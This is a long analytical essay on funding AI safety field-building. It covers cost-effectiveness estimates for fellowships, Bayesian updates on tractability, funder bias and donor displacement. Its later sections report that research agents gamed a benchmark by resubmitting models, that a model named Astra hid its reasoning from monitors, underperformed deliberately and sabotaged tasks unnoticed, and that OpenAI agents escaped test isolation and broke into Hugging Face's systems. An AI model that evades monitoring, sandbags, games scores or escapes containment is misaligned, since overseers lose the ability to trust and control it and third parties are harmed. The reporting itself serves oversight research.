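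The Center then makes the example more realistic in stages. The table shows its estimates of QARYs per million dollars for four student programmes. Each column includes the adjustments from the columns before it.

| Programme | Budget | Actual costs and numbers | Career prospects | Ability and topic | Productivity, leaving AI and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high-school students) | $9M | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
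| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The last stage divides the estimates by between 20 and 70, mostly because the Center values research 20% less for each year it is delayed. The Center argues that young research fields grow exponentially and that early researchers influence everyone who follows. For the ten undergraduates, this discount alone would reduce 58 QARYs per million dollars to about 3.

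Someone who agrees with Ord that early research is often misdirected might reverse the discount. Center for AI Safety staff consider someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay. That person would value work done eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD, about 26 times as highly as the Center does. This difference hardly changes the ranking of most student programmes, because their participants start research at similar times, but it could affect whether a funder chooses to support students or people who are already researchers.

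Relevance matters even more. A 10% chance of moving someone from an irrelevant topic to one that is 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness is worth ten QARYs for each year of standard research. If the new topic is only as relevant as adversarial robustness, the same chance is worth a tenth of a QARY. The Center says that two plausible views about relevance could change the final estimate a thousandfold. The scores are its own judgements, so a funder who disagrees about which research is useful can use the same method but would have to recalculate the results with different scores.

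Programmes for working researchers scored highest. A social event at the NeurIPS conference cost $5,200 and scored 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, compared with 3,300 for a workshop there and 390 for a prize competition. The event cost only about $15 per guest, and many guests were professors, each of whom the Center counts as ten research scientists. The Center needed to assume only a very slight shift in the guests' research to get this result. A shift that small would be almost impossible to detect, which makes this score, the highest in the model, one of the hardest to check.

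These figures are averages, and socials at one conference could not use a million dollars. The value of additional spending can differ from the average, as the workshop shows. It cost $110,000 and produced an estimated 360 QARYs. The Center estimates that it would have produced 250 with $75,000 less prize money. By these estimates, the first $35,000 produced about 7,100 QARYs per million dollars, and the remaining $75,000 about 1,500.

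The Center also compares its programmes with paying a researcher to work on safety. It estimates that funding a scientist for a year produces 170 QARYs per million dollars, fewer than undergraduate stipends but slightly more than the student group. This estimate assumes the scientist is ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher, while most of the students are assumed to be about average. An average scientist would produce about 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group would then appear eight times as cost-effective as hiring directly. One reader looked for the tenfold assumption in the published code and couldn't find it.

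The Center calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and says it made most of them second-hand after a moment's thought. It asked people who had run the programmes what participants would otherwise have worked on, instead of asking the participants before and after the programmes. The Atlas Fellowship's organisers were too busy to help, so the Center leaned towards optimistic assumptions about their programme, but it still came last. A reader asked which important inputs came from programme data and which from the Center's own views, and the article doesn't make this clear.

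The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which programme to fund. The model is more useful for deciding what to measure. A small error in the number of participants hardly matters, but the estimates depend heavily on what people would have worked on without the programme, and that information is also missing from MATS's alumni figures.

### Can the field absorb more people?

Training adds less to the field if its graduates have nobody to supervise them or nowhere to work. Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that finding a mentor was often a roadblock for new researchers. But willing mentors don't seem especially scarce at MATS. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part. MATS had more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 and 1.2 in 2026.

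Good mentors may still be scarce. In the 2024 survey, alumni got the least from mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience. Experienced researchers also give up some of their own research to mentor, and the $40,800 cost per fellow probably doesn't include all of that. If 100 mentors each spent a tenth of their time on a ten-week programme, they would give up about two years of research in total, while 120 fellows would do about 23 years' worth. The exchange looks good if fellows' work is at least a tenth as valuable per year as their mentors', even before counting any effect on the fellows' later careers. With much weaker fellows, the lost research could be worth more than what the programme gains.

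The number of jobs may be a tighter limit. By the headcounts for 2022 and 2025, the field was growing by roughly 300 people a year. If MATS took 120 fellows three times a year and 75% of them stayed in the field, it would supply 270 people a year by itself. Other programmes are growing too, so unless organisations create jobs much faster, more graduates will compete for each one.

Some people already seem to be queuing for jobs. In the 2024 survey, 39% of MATS alumni said job recommendations would help them. One had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful. The 29% who were doing independent research count as successes in the placement rate, but some of them may have preferred a job. The fellows who went on to a second fellowship could have been learning something new or waiting for a vacancy.

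Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks a shortage of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers is holding back the field's growth, and that this has made jobs and programmes very selective. If he is right, someone who starts or runs an organisation is worth more to the field than another junior researcher, because they create jobs for others. MATS says 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organisations or teams, and in autumn 2026 it added a track for founders and field-builders.

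Managers take longer to develop than course graduates. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists managing researchers and planning events among the jobs in field-building, and warns that university groups can easily fall apart without strong organisers. BlueDot's staff grew from 6 to 20 in six months, and its chief executive expects about 50 within another year. At that rate, most of the people choosing whom to train and fund will be new to the job.

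## How far should this evidence move an estimate of tractability?

Evidence that grants and fellowships bring people into AI safety should raise an estimate of tractability only slightly. Doubling the number of researchers would not reduce the danger if they studied the wrong problems or AI companies ignored their results. There is much better evidence that money can build the field than that a larger field lowers the risk.

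### From dollars to lower risk

Before a dollar of field-building prevents any harm, it has to bring in people who would not otherwise have joined. They have to produce useful research, AI developers have to adopt it, and the adopted methods have to stop a catastrophe. Each step is a ratio of percentages, and tractability is their product:

tractability = (% more people ÷ % more money) × (% more useful research ÷ % more people) × (% more research in use ÷ % more useful research) × (% of the risk removed ÷ % more research in use)

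In a hypothetical field, 10% more money brings in 8% more people, who produce 5% more useful research. Developers adopt enough of it to increase the safety research in use by 2%, and this removes 0.2% of the risk. If a better study of fellowships showed that the money brought in 9% more people, the share of risk removed would rise from 0.2% to 0.225%. If the methods in use turned out to be a tenth as effective as assumed, it would fall to 0.02%.

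Programme data mostly test the first step, and only imperfectly, because nobody knows how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. Publications and citations are weak evidence about the second step. Some alumni work at AI companies, where they may make safety methods easier to adopt, but a job title doesn't show that the employer trained or released a model differently.

Some of the funded work has been adopted. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench and LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to check new models for dangerous cybersecurity and biology skills before release. It also supported Redwood Research's early work on AI control, which the UK's AI Security Institute has since taken up. Coefficient Giving cites such examples as evidence that philanthropy can meaningfully reduce the worst risks from AI. They show that people use the work, which a placement rate doesn't measure. But a test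 for dangerous skills reduces the danger only if a bad result makes a developer change its plans.

### How much should a good result count?

A funder can use Bayes' rule to combine new evidence with what it already believed. The funder lists several possible values for tractability and gives each a weight. It then multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the evidence (the chance of seeing it if that value were correct) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

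Suppose a funder is unsure whether doubling the effort on AI safety would remove 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the risk. In one case, it learns that a fellowship has good placement results. In another, it learns that researchers have found a way to stop capable AI systems from deceiving their supervisors, and that the method still works in tests they did not use to develop it. The numbers in the table are invented.

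| Share of the risk removed by a doubling | Weight before | Likelihood of good placement | Weight after good placement | Likelihood of technical result | Weight after technical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Mean tractability | 1.45% | | 2.0% | | 4.1% |

Good placement raises the mean only to about 2.0% because it is fairly likely whether or not the problem is tractable. A field that is making no progress can still hire people. Placement may be somewhat better in a field with promising research, so the likelihoods differ, but good placement is only twice as likely under the highest value as under the lowest. The technical result is 12 times as likely under the highest value as under the lowest, and it raises the mean to about 4.1%.

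The five fellowships recruit similar people for the same employers, so a strong job market would improve placements at all of them. A funder could easily overcount their good results by treating them as five independent pieces of evidence, which would raise the mean to 4.2%, slightly higher than after the technical result. Placement data also doesn't measure whether the research is useful.

The estimate also depends heavily on the weight given to the most optimistic value. Before any evidence, the 10% possibility has a weight of only 0.1 but contributes 1.0 of the mean's 1.45 percentage points. A funder who gave it a weight of 0.02, and the other two values 0.55 and 0.43, would start with a mean of about 0.7% and reach only 1.7% after the technical result. Two funders can therefore interpret a study the same way and still reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of two.

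### Coefficient Giving's late update

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has described a case in which his own organisation misjudged tractability. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it had spent too slowly on technical safety research, to which it committed roughly $50 million in 2024. It had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. Berger thought it had not revised its view fast enough as progress in AI changed the potential returns to this work.

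Better AI systems helped by letting researchers test ideas that had been mostly theoretical. When Karnofsky worried in 2016 about a system that would tamper with its own reward, nobody had one capable enough to study. By 2025 there was suggestive evidence of models trying to preserve themselves and exploiting the limits of human oversight, so researchers could test countermeasures. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported that the main constraint had shifted from a shortage of useful research directions to a shortage of money and people. Technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

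Coefficient Giving's earlier disappointment counts as evidence, but it came from research on much weaker systems. In the invented example, a funder that looked for the technical result and didn't find it would lower its estimate from 1.45% to about 0.9%. If it later thought there was a 50% chance that AI had changed enough to make the failure irrelevant, it should raise its estimate halfway back, to about 1.2%. Old results, including successes, become weaker evidence as the technology changes.

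The admission is still a funder's judgement about its own field, and Berger cautioned in 2025 that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out. More productive research doesn't make the whole problem more tractable if the problem is growing even faster. If researchers learn twice as much per dollar but need to learn three times as much to make the new systems safe, doubling effort will solve a smaller share of the problem than before.

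### Can AI systems do the research?

The second step, from people to useful research, could change completely if AI systems can do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known failures in small AI models, including deception, flattering users and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its score on three to five benchmarks and tried again. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

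For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues then picked for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so probably owed something to luck. On deception, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic highlighted a wider difference, with the agents closing 85% of the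 gap to a perfect score and the humans closing 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers.

The cost probably matters more to a funder than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing used for training, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. If money can buy research this way, a shortage of trained people will hold the field back less. However, AI companies can buy the same research, and they have commercial reasons to want models that don't obey hidden instructions, so a philanthropist who paid for it might only save them money.

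The agents could make progress only because they had a score to improve. New or rare failures may have no benchmark, and some may appear only after a system has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that, for this reason, alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. A funder might therefore achieve more by paying for tests of failures that nobody yet measures than by paying for more attempts to fix familiar ones.

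In a more realistic trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same test, which covered only the ten failures, so the similar scores don't mean the two versions were about equally safe.

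In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research has no clear test of success and is hard even for experts to judge. Automated work on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Good benchmark scores can't rule out these errors. A developer who missed them might release a dangerous system believing it was safe, so more research of this kind could increase the risk. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to judge.

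### Do AI developers use what researchers find?

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. They looked for it partly by reading each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

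OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) already reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

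OpenAI also concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Flags are less informative when a model is harder to monitor. If OpenAI's monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. But OpenAI saw the evasion mainly when it had asked Astra to evade, and other tests also favoured Astra, so some of the improvement is probably real.

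The decline is discouraging because OpenAI already understood the value of readable reasoning. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI still built Astra with looped Transformers, which run information through the same network layers repeatedly and can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

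In this case the research had reached the developer, and some of its authors worked there. Another paper on the subject might not have made a difference, but a standard that bound every company might have. Policy work can also fail. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model, and opponents of AI safety rules became better organised. Berger wondered whether avoidable oversteps by safety advocates had contributed to the backlash, in which case some advocacy made adoption less likely.

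The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, raises more serious doubts about adoption. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had appeared more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs.

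The models were running with reduced safeguards, so methods OpenAI already had might have prevented the attack. The attack therefore doesn't show that safety methods are useless. But a larger field wouldn't obviously have helped a company that failed to act on its own warnings. OpenAI had introduced stricter isolation, fuller monitoring and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally by the time it released Astra. If developers adopt precautions mainly after accidents, research may go unused for years, although having it ready would still help them respond faster.

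How far this evidence should move the estimate is a matter of judgement. Someone might give a result like Chen and colleagues' likelihoods of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 under the three values of tractability in the table, which would raise the mean from 1.45% to about 2.2%. These likelihoods are closer together than those for the invented technical result because agents could correct familiar failures in small models even if the dangerous failures were very hard to fix. If the same person gave the Hugging Face attack and Astra's decline in monitorability combined likelihoods of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean would fall back to about 1.7%. Other choices are reasonable, but only much more lopsided ones would move the estimate by a factor of ten.

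### What is a small trial worth?

A small trial is valuable when its result could change a much larger decision. Coefficient Giving had long doubted that it could find good ways to promote economic growth in poor countries. It made some exploratory grants, saw encouraging early signs, and then planned a programme of at least $30 million over three years. The fellowship that became MATS also began small, with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and a first group of five fellows.

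Suppose the funder in the invented example has $100 million to spend. Its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it still makes a grant, corresponds to a tractability of 2%. At 1.45% it would spend the money on something else. It can first pay for a trial that has a 16.5% chance of producing the technical result, which is the chance implied by the table. Success would raise its estimate to about 4.1%, so it would fund AI safety and do about twice as much good with the money as it could elsewhere. The trial is therefore worth

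16.5% × (4.14 − 2) ÷ 2 × $100 million = about $17.6 million

Even a $1 million trial that was likely to fail would be a bargain. But a trial that measured only placement would be worth nothing to this funder, because even a good result would leave the funder's estimate just below the bar. If the bar were 1.8% instead, the placement trial would be worth about $4 million.

A failed trial can also be useful. If the bar were 1%, the funder would support AI safety without a trial. A failed technical trial would lower the funder's estimate to about 0.9%, so it would send the money elsewhere. The chance to redirect the money would be worth almost $7 million.

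These sums assume that the result arrives before the funder has to decide and still holds at a larger scale. A two-year trial is much less useful if transformative AI might arrive in three. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a programme that does well with five carefully chosen fellows may do worse with hundreds. No trial can directly test the last step, whether using safety methods lowers the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Funders have to use smaller failures as a proxy.

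### Deciding in advance what would count against the work

A funder can conclude from successful research that the problem is tractable and deserves more money, and from an AI system breaking into another company that the danger is growing and deserves more money. The second conclusion may be correct, since an accident can be a good reason to raise an estimate of scale. But if a funder treats every outcome as a reason to spend more, even a trial with a bad result won't teach it anything about tractability.

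Bayes' rule requires the average of a funder's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, to equal its present estimate. If the technical result would raise the estimate from 1.45% to 4.1%, its absence has to lower the estimate to about 0.9%. A funder that raises its estimate after each success and doesn't lower it after each failure will become more optimistic even if the work is useless.

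To avoid this, the funder can write down what it expects before making a grant. It might predict that at least two leading AI developers will use a method in a released model by the end of 2028, and commit to lowering its estimate and halving the next grant if they don't. Chen and colleagues used a similar safeguard. Each agent had to describe its method and its reasons for choosing it before seeing any results, and could not change the description afterwards.

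When Karnofsky made AI risk a priority in 2016, he promised a formal review in about a year. Setting a date was useful, but he did not say then what result would lead him to cut back.

Coefficient Giving's staff already make forecasts about individual grants. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of them, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, so events given a 60% chance happened roughly 60% of the time. Events given more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. Overall, the forecasts were only somewhat more accurate than answering 50% to every question. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

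Most of Prieto's examples are about early steps, such as whether a grantee will hire staff or an expert will think well of its work. But one from farm animal welfare predicted a later outcome, that a grantee would play a leading role in securing more than 20 new cage-free commitments by the end of 2019. A funder of AI safety could make the same kind of forecast about what AI developers will do.

### Funders as judges of their own grants

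At Coefficient Giving, the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, because they knew the grantee best. Prieto warns that staff may choose events that are easy to predict, or interpret ambiguous results in their own favour, perhaps without realising it. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring and may differ from those already scored.

This kind of bias can remove most of the value of a favourable report. Suppose the funder's own staff always recognise the invented technical result when it happens, but also report success 30% of the time when it doesn't. A reported success should raise the estimate from 1.45% to only 2.2%, not 4.1%.

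Grantmakers have reasons to judge their own grants generously. If they conclude that a programme failed, they criticise their own earlier decision and perhaps put their next budget at risk. Personal ties can matter too. Berger calls MATS one of Coefficient Giving's best early bets, and discloses that his wife works there. He has also called the organisation's 2016 view of AI, and the resulting field-building, very prescient. He may well be right that Karnofsky foresaw the importance of AI, but this doesn't show that field-building reduced the danger.

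AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic tested its own model as a researcher, and OpenAI assessed the alignment of its own product. Anthropic has published its code, so others can repeat the experiment on open models.

An outside investigation can considerably change what people believe about an incident. People had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face directly, but the research institute METR found that about 700 did, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Coefficient Giving says that the chief scientist of Redwood Research helped with an independent investigation of the attack. He could be independent of OpenAI, but he would be badly placed to judge Coefficient Giving's grants, because it funds Redwood. Most experts on AI safety depend on Coefficient Giving's money or may want it later, so an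 independent evaluator would probably have to come from another field and would need technical advice. Coefficient Giving could at least stop its grantmakers from scoring their own forecasts. This would cost very little, and it matters more now that fewer people have to approve each grant.

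## Does money from other funders erode the advantage?

Money from other funders erodes the advantage of a neglected field when it pays for work that a donor would otherwise have funded. It can also make a donor's own grants more useful, for example by letting a group accept money it would have had to refuse. Both effects are visible in AI safety, which has received a lot of new money since 2024.

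### After a sixfold rise

Coefficient Giving's commitments rose roughly sixfold, from $168 million in 2024 to about $1 billion in 2026. Under logarithmic returns, where every doubling of resources yields the same gain, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total resources. If the whole field grew sixfold and nothing else changed, a marginal dollar would do about a sixth as much good as in 2024. If returns diminished more slowly, the dollar would keep more of its value: about 41% with square-root returns, and about 51% with the η of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell.

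Total philanthropic funding probably did grow about that fast. But R stands for the resources at work on the problem, and a grant approved this year may pay for a researcher in 2028. Full-time staff grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, a rate that would double their number in two years. If R is measured in staff, the next unit of effort would keep about half its value, so the estimate of a sixth may be too pessimistic.

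To cancel the fall, k would have to rise sixfold, through scale, tractability or both. Through scale alone, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% in 2024 would now have to put it at 18%. Someone who already put it at 20% can't rely on scale alone, because six times 20% is 120%. For the most worried funders, much of the increase would have to come from tractability. If doubling the effort would have solved 1% of the problem in 2024, it would have to solve up to 6% now. Multiplying both scale and tractability by about two and a half would also be enough.

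Coefficient Giving claims that tractability has risen. In October 2025, it said it saw many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, because AI had given safety researchers better tools, more qualified researchers were interested, and politicians had become more receptive. It did not quantify the improvement. Support for a large rise in scale is weaker. Between AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys, researchers' median estimate of extinction risk doubled, but the mean hardly changed.

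Shorter timelines could offset part of the fall in the value of an extra dollar. Suppose returns are logarithmic in everything the field spends before transformative AI arrives. Spending $168 million a year for ten years comes to $1.7 billion, and spending $1 billion a year for four years comes to $4 billion. The next dollar would then keep about 42% of its value instead of 17%. This calculation overstates what fast spending achieves, because some research takes years however much money it has.

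A funder can also have good reason to expand while the marginal value falls. Berger admitted that Coefficient Giving spent too slowly on technical research in 2024. If its last grant that year was six times as good as its funding bar required, then under logarithmic returns it could spend six times as much before reaching the bar. Coefficient Giving treats its rising total spending as a proxy for the number of exciting opportunities it finds. But the total would also rise if it accepted weaker grants, so spending alone can't show that k has gone up.

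### When a gift replaces someone else's

Displacement is one donor's gift replacing money that another donor would have given. Suppose another donor would have paid a share d of a grant. Someone who pays for all of it adds only the remaining share to the project, and frees the other donor's money for something else:

net value = (1 − d) × value of own grant + d × value of the other donor's next-best use

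If the grant does 10 units of good per dollar, the other donor's next-best use does 3, and d is 0.8, the net value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. A project worth only 5 that nobody else would fund would be a better choice. The table shows how the result changes with d and with the other donor's next-best use.

| Share the other donor would have paid (d) | Net value if the next-best use is worth 3 | Net value if the next-best use is worth 9 |
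|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −1 | 17 | 11 |

The last row describes a gift that attracts money instead of replacing it. If a group caps Good Ventures' share of its budget at half, each outside dollar can let it accept another from Good Ventures. The two dollars do 20 units of good, and subtracting the 3 that the second dollar would have done elsewhere leaves 17. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches, but these only count this way if it would otherwise have withheld the money.

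In AI safety the other donor is often Coefficient Giving, which would probably spend the freed money on a grant near its funding bar or save it for a later grant. Displacement therefore matters little to a donor who trusts Coefficient Giving's judgement and thinks its bar is high. It matters more to a donor who disagrees about what is worth funding, because the freed money goes to things that donor values less.

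Nobody can observe d directly. A charity has an incentive to tell each donor that nobody else would pay, so asking the other donors is more informative, but they may not want to answer.

### The waiting game

Karnofsky described this problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* in December 2014. Alice and Bob are both willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to pay, they can keep their own money for something else, so each does best by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to give. Karnofsky preferred that they be honest and each pay half.

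GiveWell faced a real case that year, when a donor privately mentioned a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million, and the donor, who was especially keen on the charity, preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the gift towards its own target, it would recommend that other donors give $1 million less, so SCI would still end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the year, SCI would have received $7.3 million. They agreed on a target of $6.8 million.

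In the formula, d would have been 1 with full use of the information and 0 with secrecy, and the compromise made it 0.5. The compromise reduced the reward for secrecy, but a donor who hid the same plan the following year would still have done better than an honest one by half a million dollars.

One reader, Michelle Hutchinson, thought Alice and Bob could cooperate more closely. One of them could fund the charity, and the other could fund whatever they agreed was next best. This works if they have similar values and their disagreements are mostly about facts. If their values differ, each still gains when the other pays for the project they both like.

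A large funder can leave smaller donors' choices with almost no effect. Good Ventures was giving somewhat more to GiveWell's top charities than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. If it had waited until the end of the year and topped each charity up to a target, a small donor's gift to one charity would have moved Good Ventures' money to another. To avoid this, Good Ventures announced its grants before most individuals gave.

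In 2015 GiveWell chose a policy it called splitting, in which a funder pays what it considers its fair share of a charity's funding gap and leaves the rest to others. Open Philanthropy (2016) published notes from a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali, who hadn't heard of splitting before but found it defensible because it doesn't require talking to every donor and doesn't discourage them from giving. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that the policy treats other donors as adversaries before they have done anything uncooperative. The objection has some force, since a charity that can use the money now has to wait while its donors protect their bargaining positions.

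Splitting is also less effective over several years. If a charity saves an extra dollar, its gap next year is a dollar smaller, and a large funder that always pays half the gap will give 50 cents less. The charity is still 50 cents ahead, so the funder gives 25 cents less the year after, and eventually its cuts add up to almost the whole dollar. This problem doesn't arise for an urgent project that must be funded this month or not at all. Donors who can act quickly therefore have an advantage, even in a field with plenty of money.

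### Can outside donors still do better?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed that outside donors could do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gave four reasons: Good Ventures declines some outstanding projects, many groups need a wider range of funders, independent donors can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes, and the field has too little money overall.

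Outsiders have the clearest advantage in funding projects that Good Ventures declines, because d is close to zero for those projects, at least with respect to Good Ventures. The need for a range of funders matters most in policy. An independent donor who spots a larger funder's mistake has an advantage only until that funder notices it too, as Coefficient Giving had done with technical safety by 2025. The general shortage of money is a reason for anyone to give, including Good Ventures, so it gives outsiders no particular advantage.

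The comparison also favours outside donors by design, because Coefficient Giving compares the grants it picks out for a new donor with Good Ventures' least valuable grants. Good Ventures' own best grants may also be several times as good as its least valuable ones. A donor with $250,000 may well get the claimed advantage, but one with $100 million would soon have to accept weaker projects.

Coefficient Giving published no calculation for the figure, which appeared in an article inviting anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. It was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving appointed a managing director in October 2026 to expand this work.

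Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, had reached a more modest estimate in late 2024, after helping to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, and he guessed that groups doing such work had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups. Under logarithmic returns, this would mean they had a third to two thirds of the money they would have had with equal access.

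Unlike Coefficient Giving, Todd was not recruiting clients for an advisory service, and his lower figure makes the bottom of Coefficient Giving's range more believable than the top. But he had just helped choose some of these groups for funding, so he wasn't neutral either. He also expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years.

Money from other funders may have eroded the advantage. In Manifund's table, Coefficient Giving's funding grows about 2.4-fold between 2025 and 2026, while other funders' grows three- to fivefold, depending on how many plans they carry out. If all the outside money goes to work that Good Ventures avoids and returns are logarithmic, an advantage of two to five times would shrink to 1.6 to 4 times with the lower growth, or 0.9 to 2.3 times with the higher. But much of the outside money goes to groups that Good Ventures also supports,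 so the advantage has probably shrunk less.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, at least, are still finding things to fund. They recommended $63 million in the main round of 2026, compared with an advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The 2024 round that Todd worked on also exceeded its target of $5 million to $15 million, reaching more than $19 million. But having more money to give may have made the evaluators less strict.

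### A shortage of grantmakers

Money can go unspent while good projects lack funding, because somebody has to find and check the projects. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but depended on a tiny number of advisers. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. He thought that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

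Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the fund hires part-time evaluators, who look at applications for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

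Muehlhauser replied that a group Coefficient Giving likes can still be short of money for several reasons:

- It wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other donors is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but too little to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar.
- It became able to use more money after its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't reassess every grantee every few months.
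- It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to review its plans.

A lack of staff explains only the last two. The value of an outside donor's gift depends heavily on which reason applies. A dollar does an unusual amount of good at a group that needs other funders. At a group below the bar, it probably does less good than a marginal Good Ventures dollar. At a group waiting in the queue, it lets work start sooner but may replace a grant that Coefficient Giving would have made later. Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. That would take very little effort and would help other funders a good deal.

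Muehlhauser also distinguished two kinds of grantmaking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly chooses among applications, whereas he wanted new staff to spend much of their time identifying missing organisations and persuading people to found them. The second kind takes far more work per dollar, and Coefficient Giving had closed a call for proposals to make time for it. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for existing groups with good records, because part-time evaluators can assess those groups fairly quickly but can't so easily create an organisation that nobody has proposed.

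A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed in March 2026, after about 20 minutes' work, that between 30 and 60 people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants full-time. If they direct $1.5 billion this year, each will direct an average of $25 million to $50 million. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named only three people on its AI safety team, which Manifund expects to give away $250 million.

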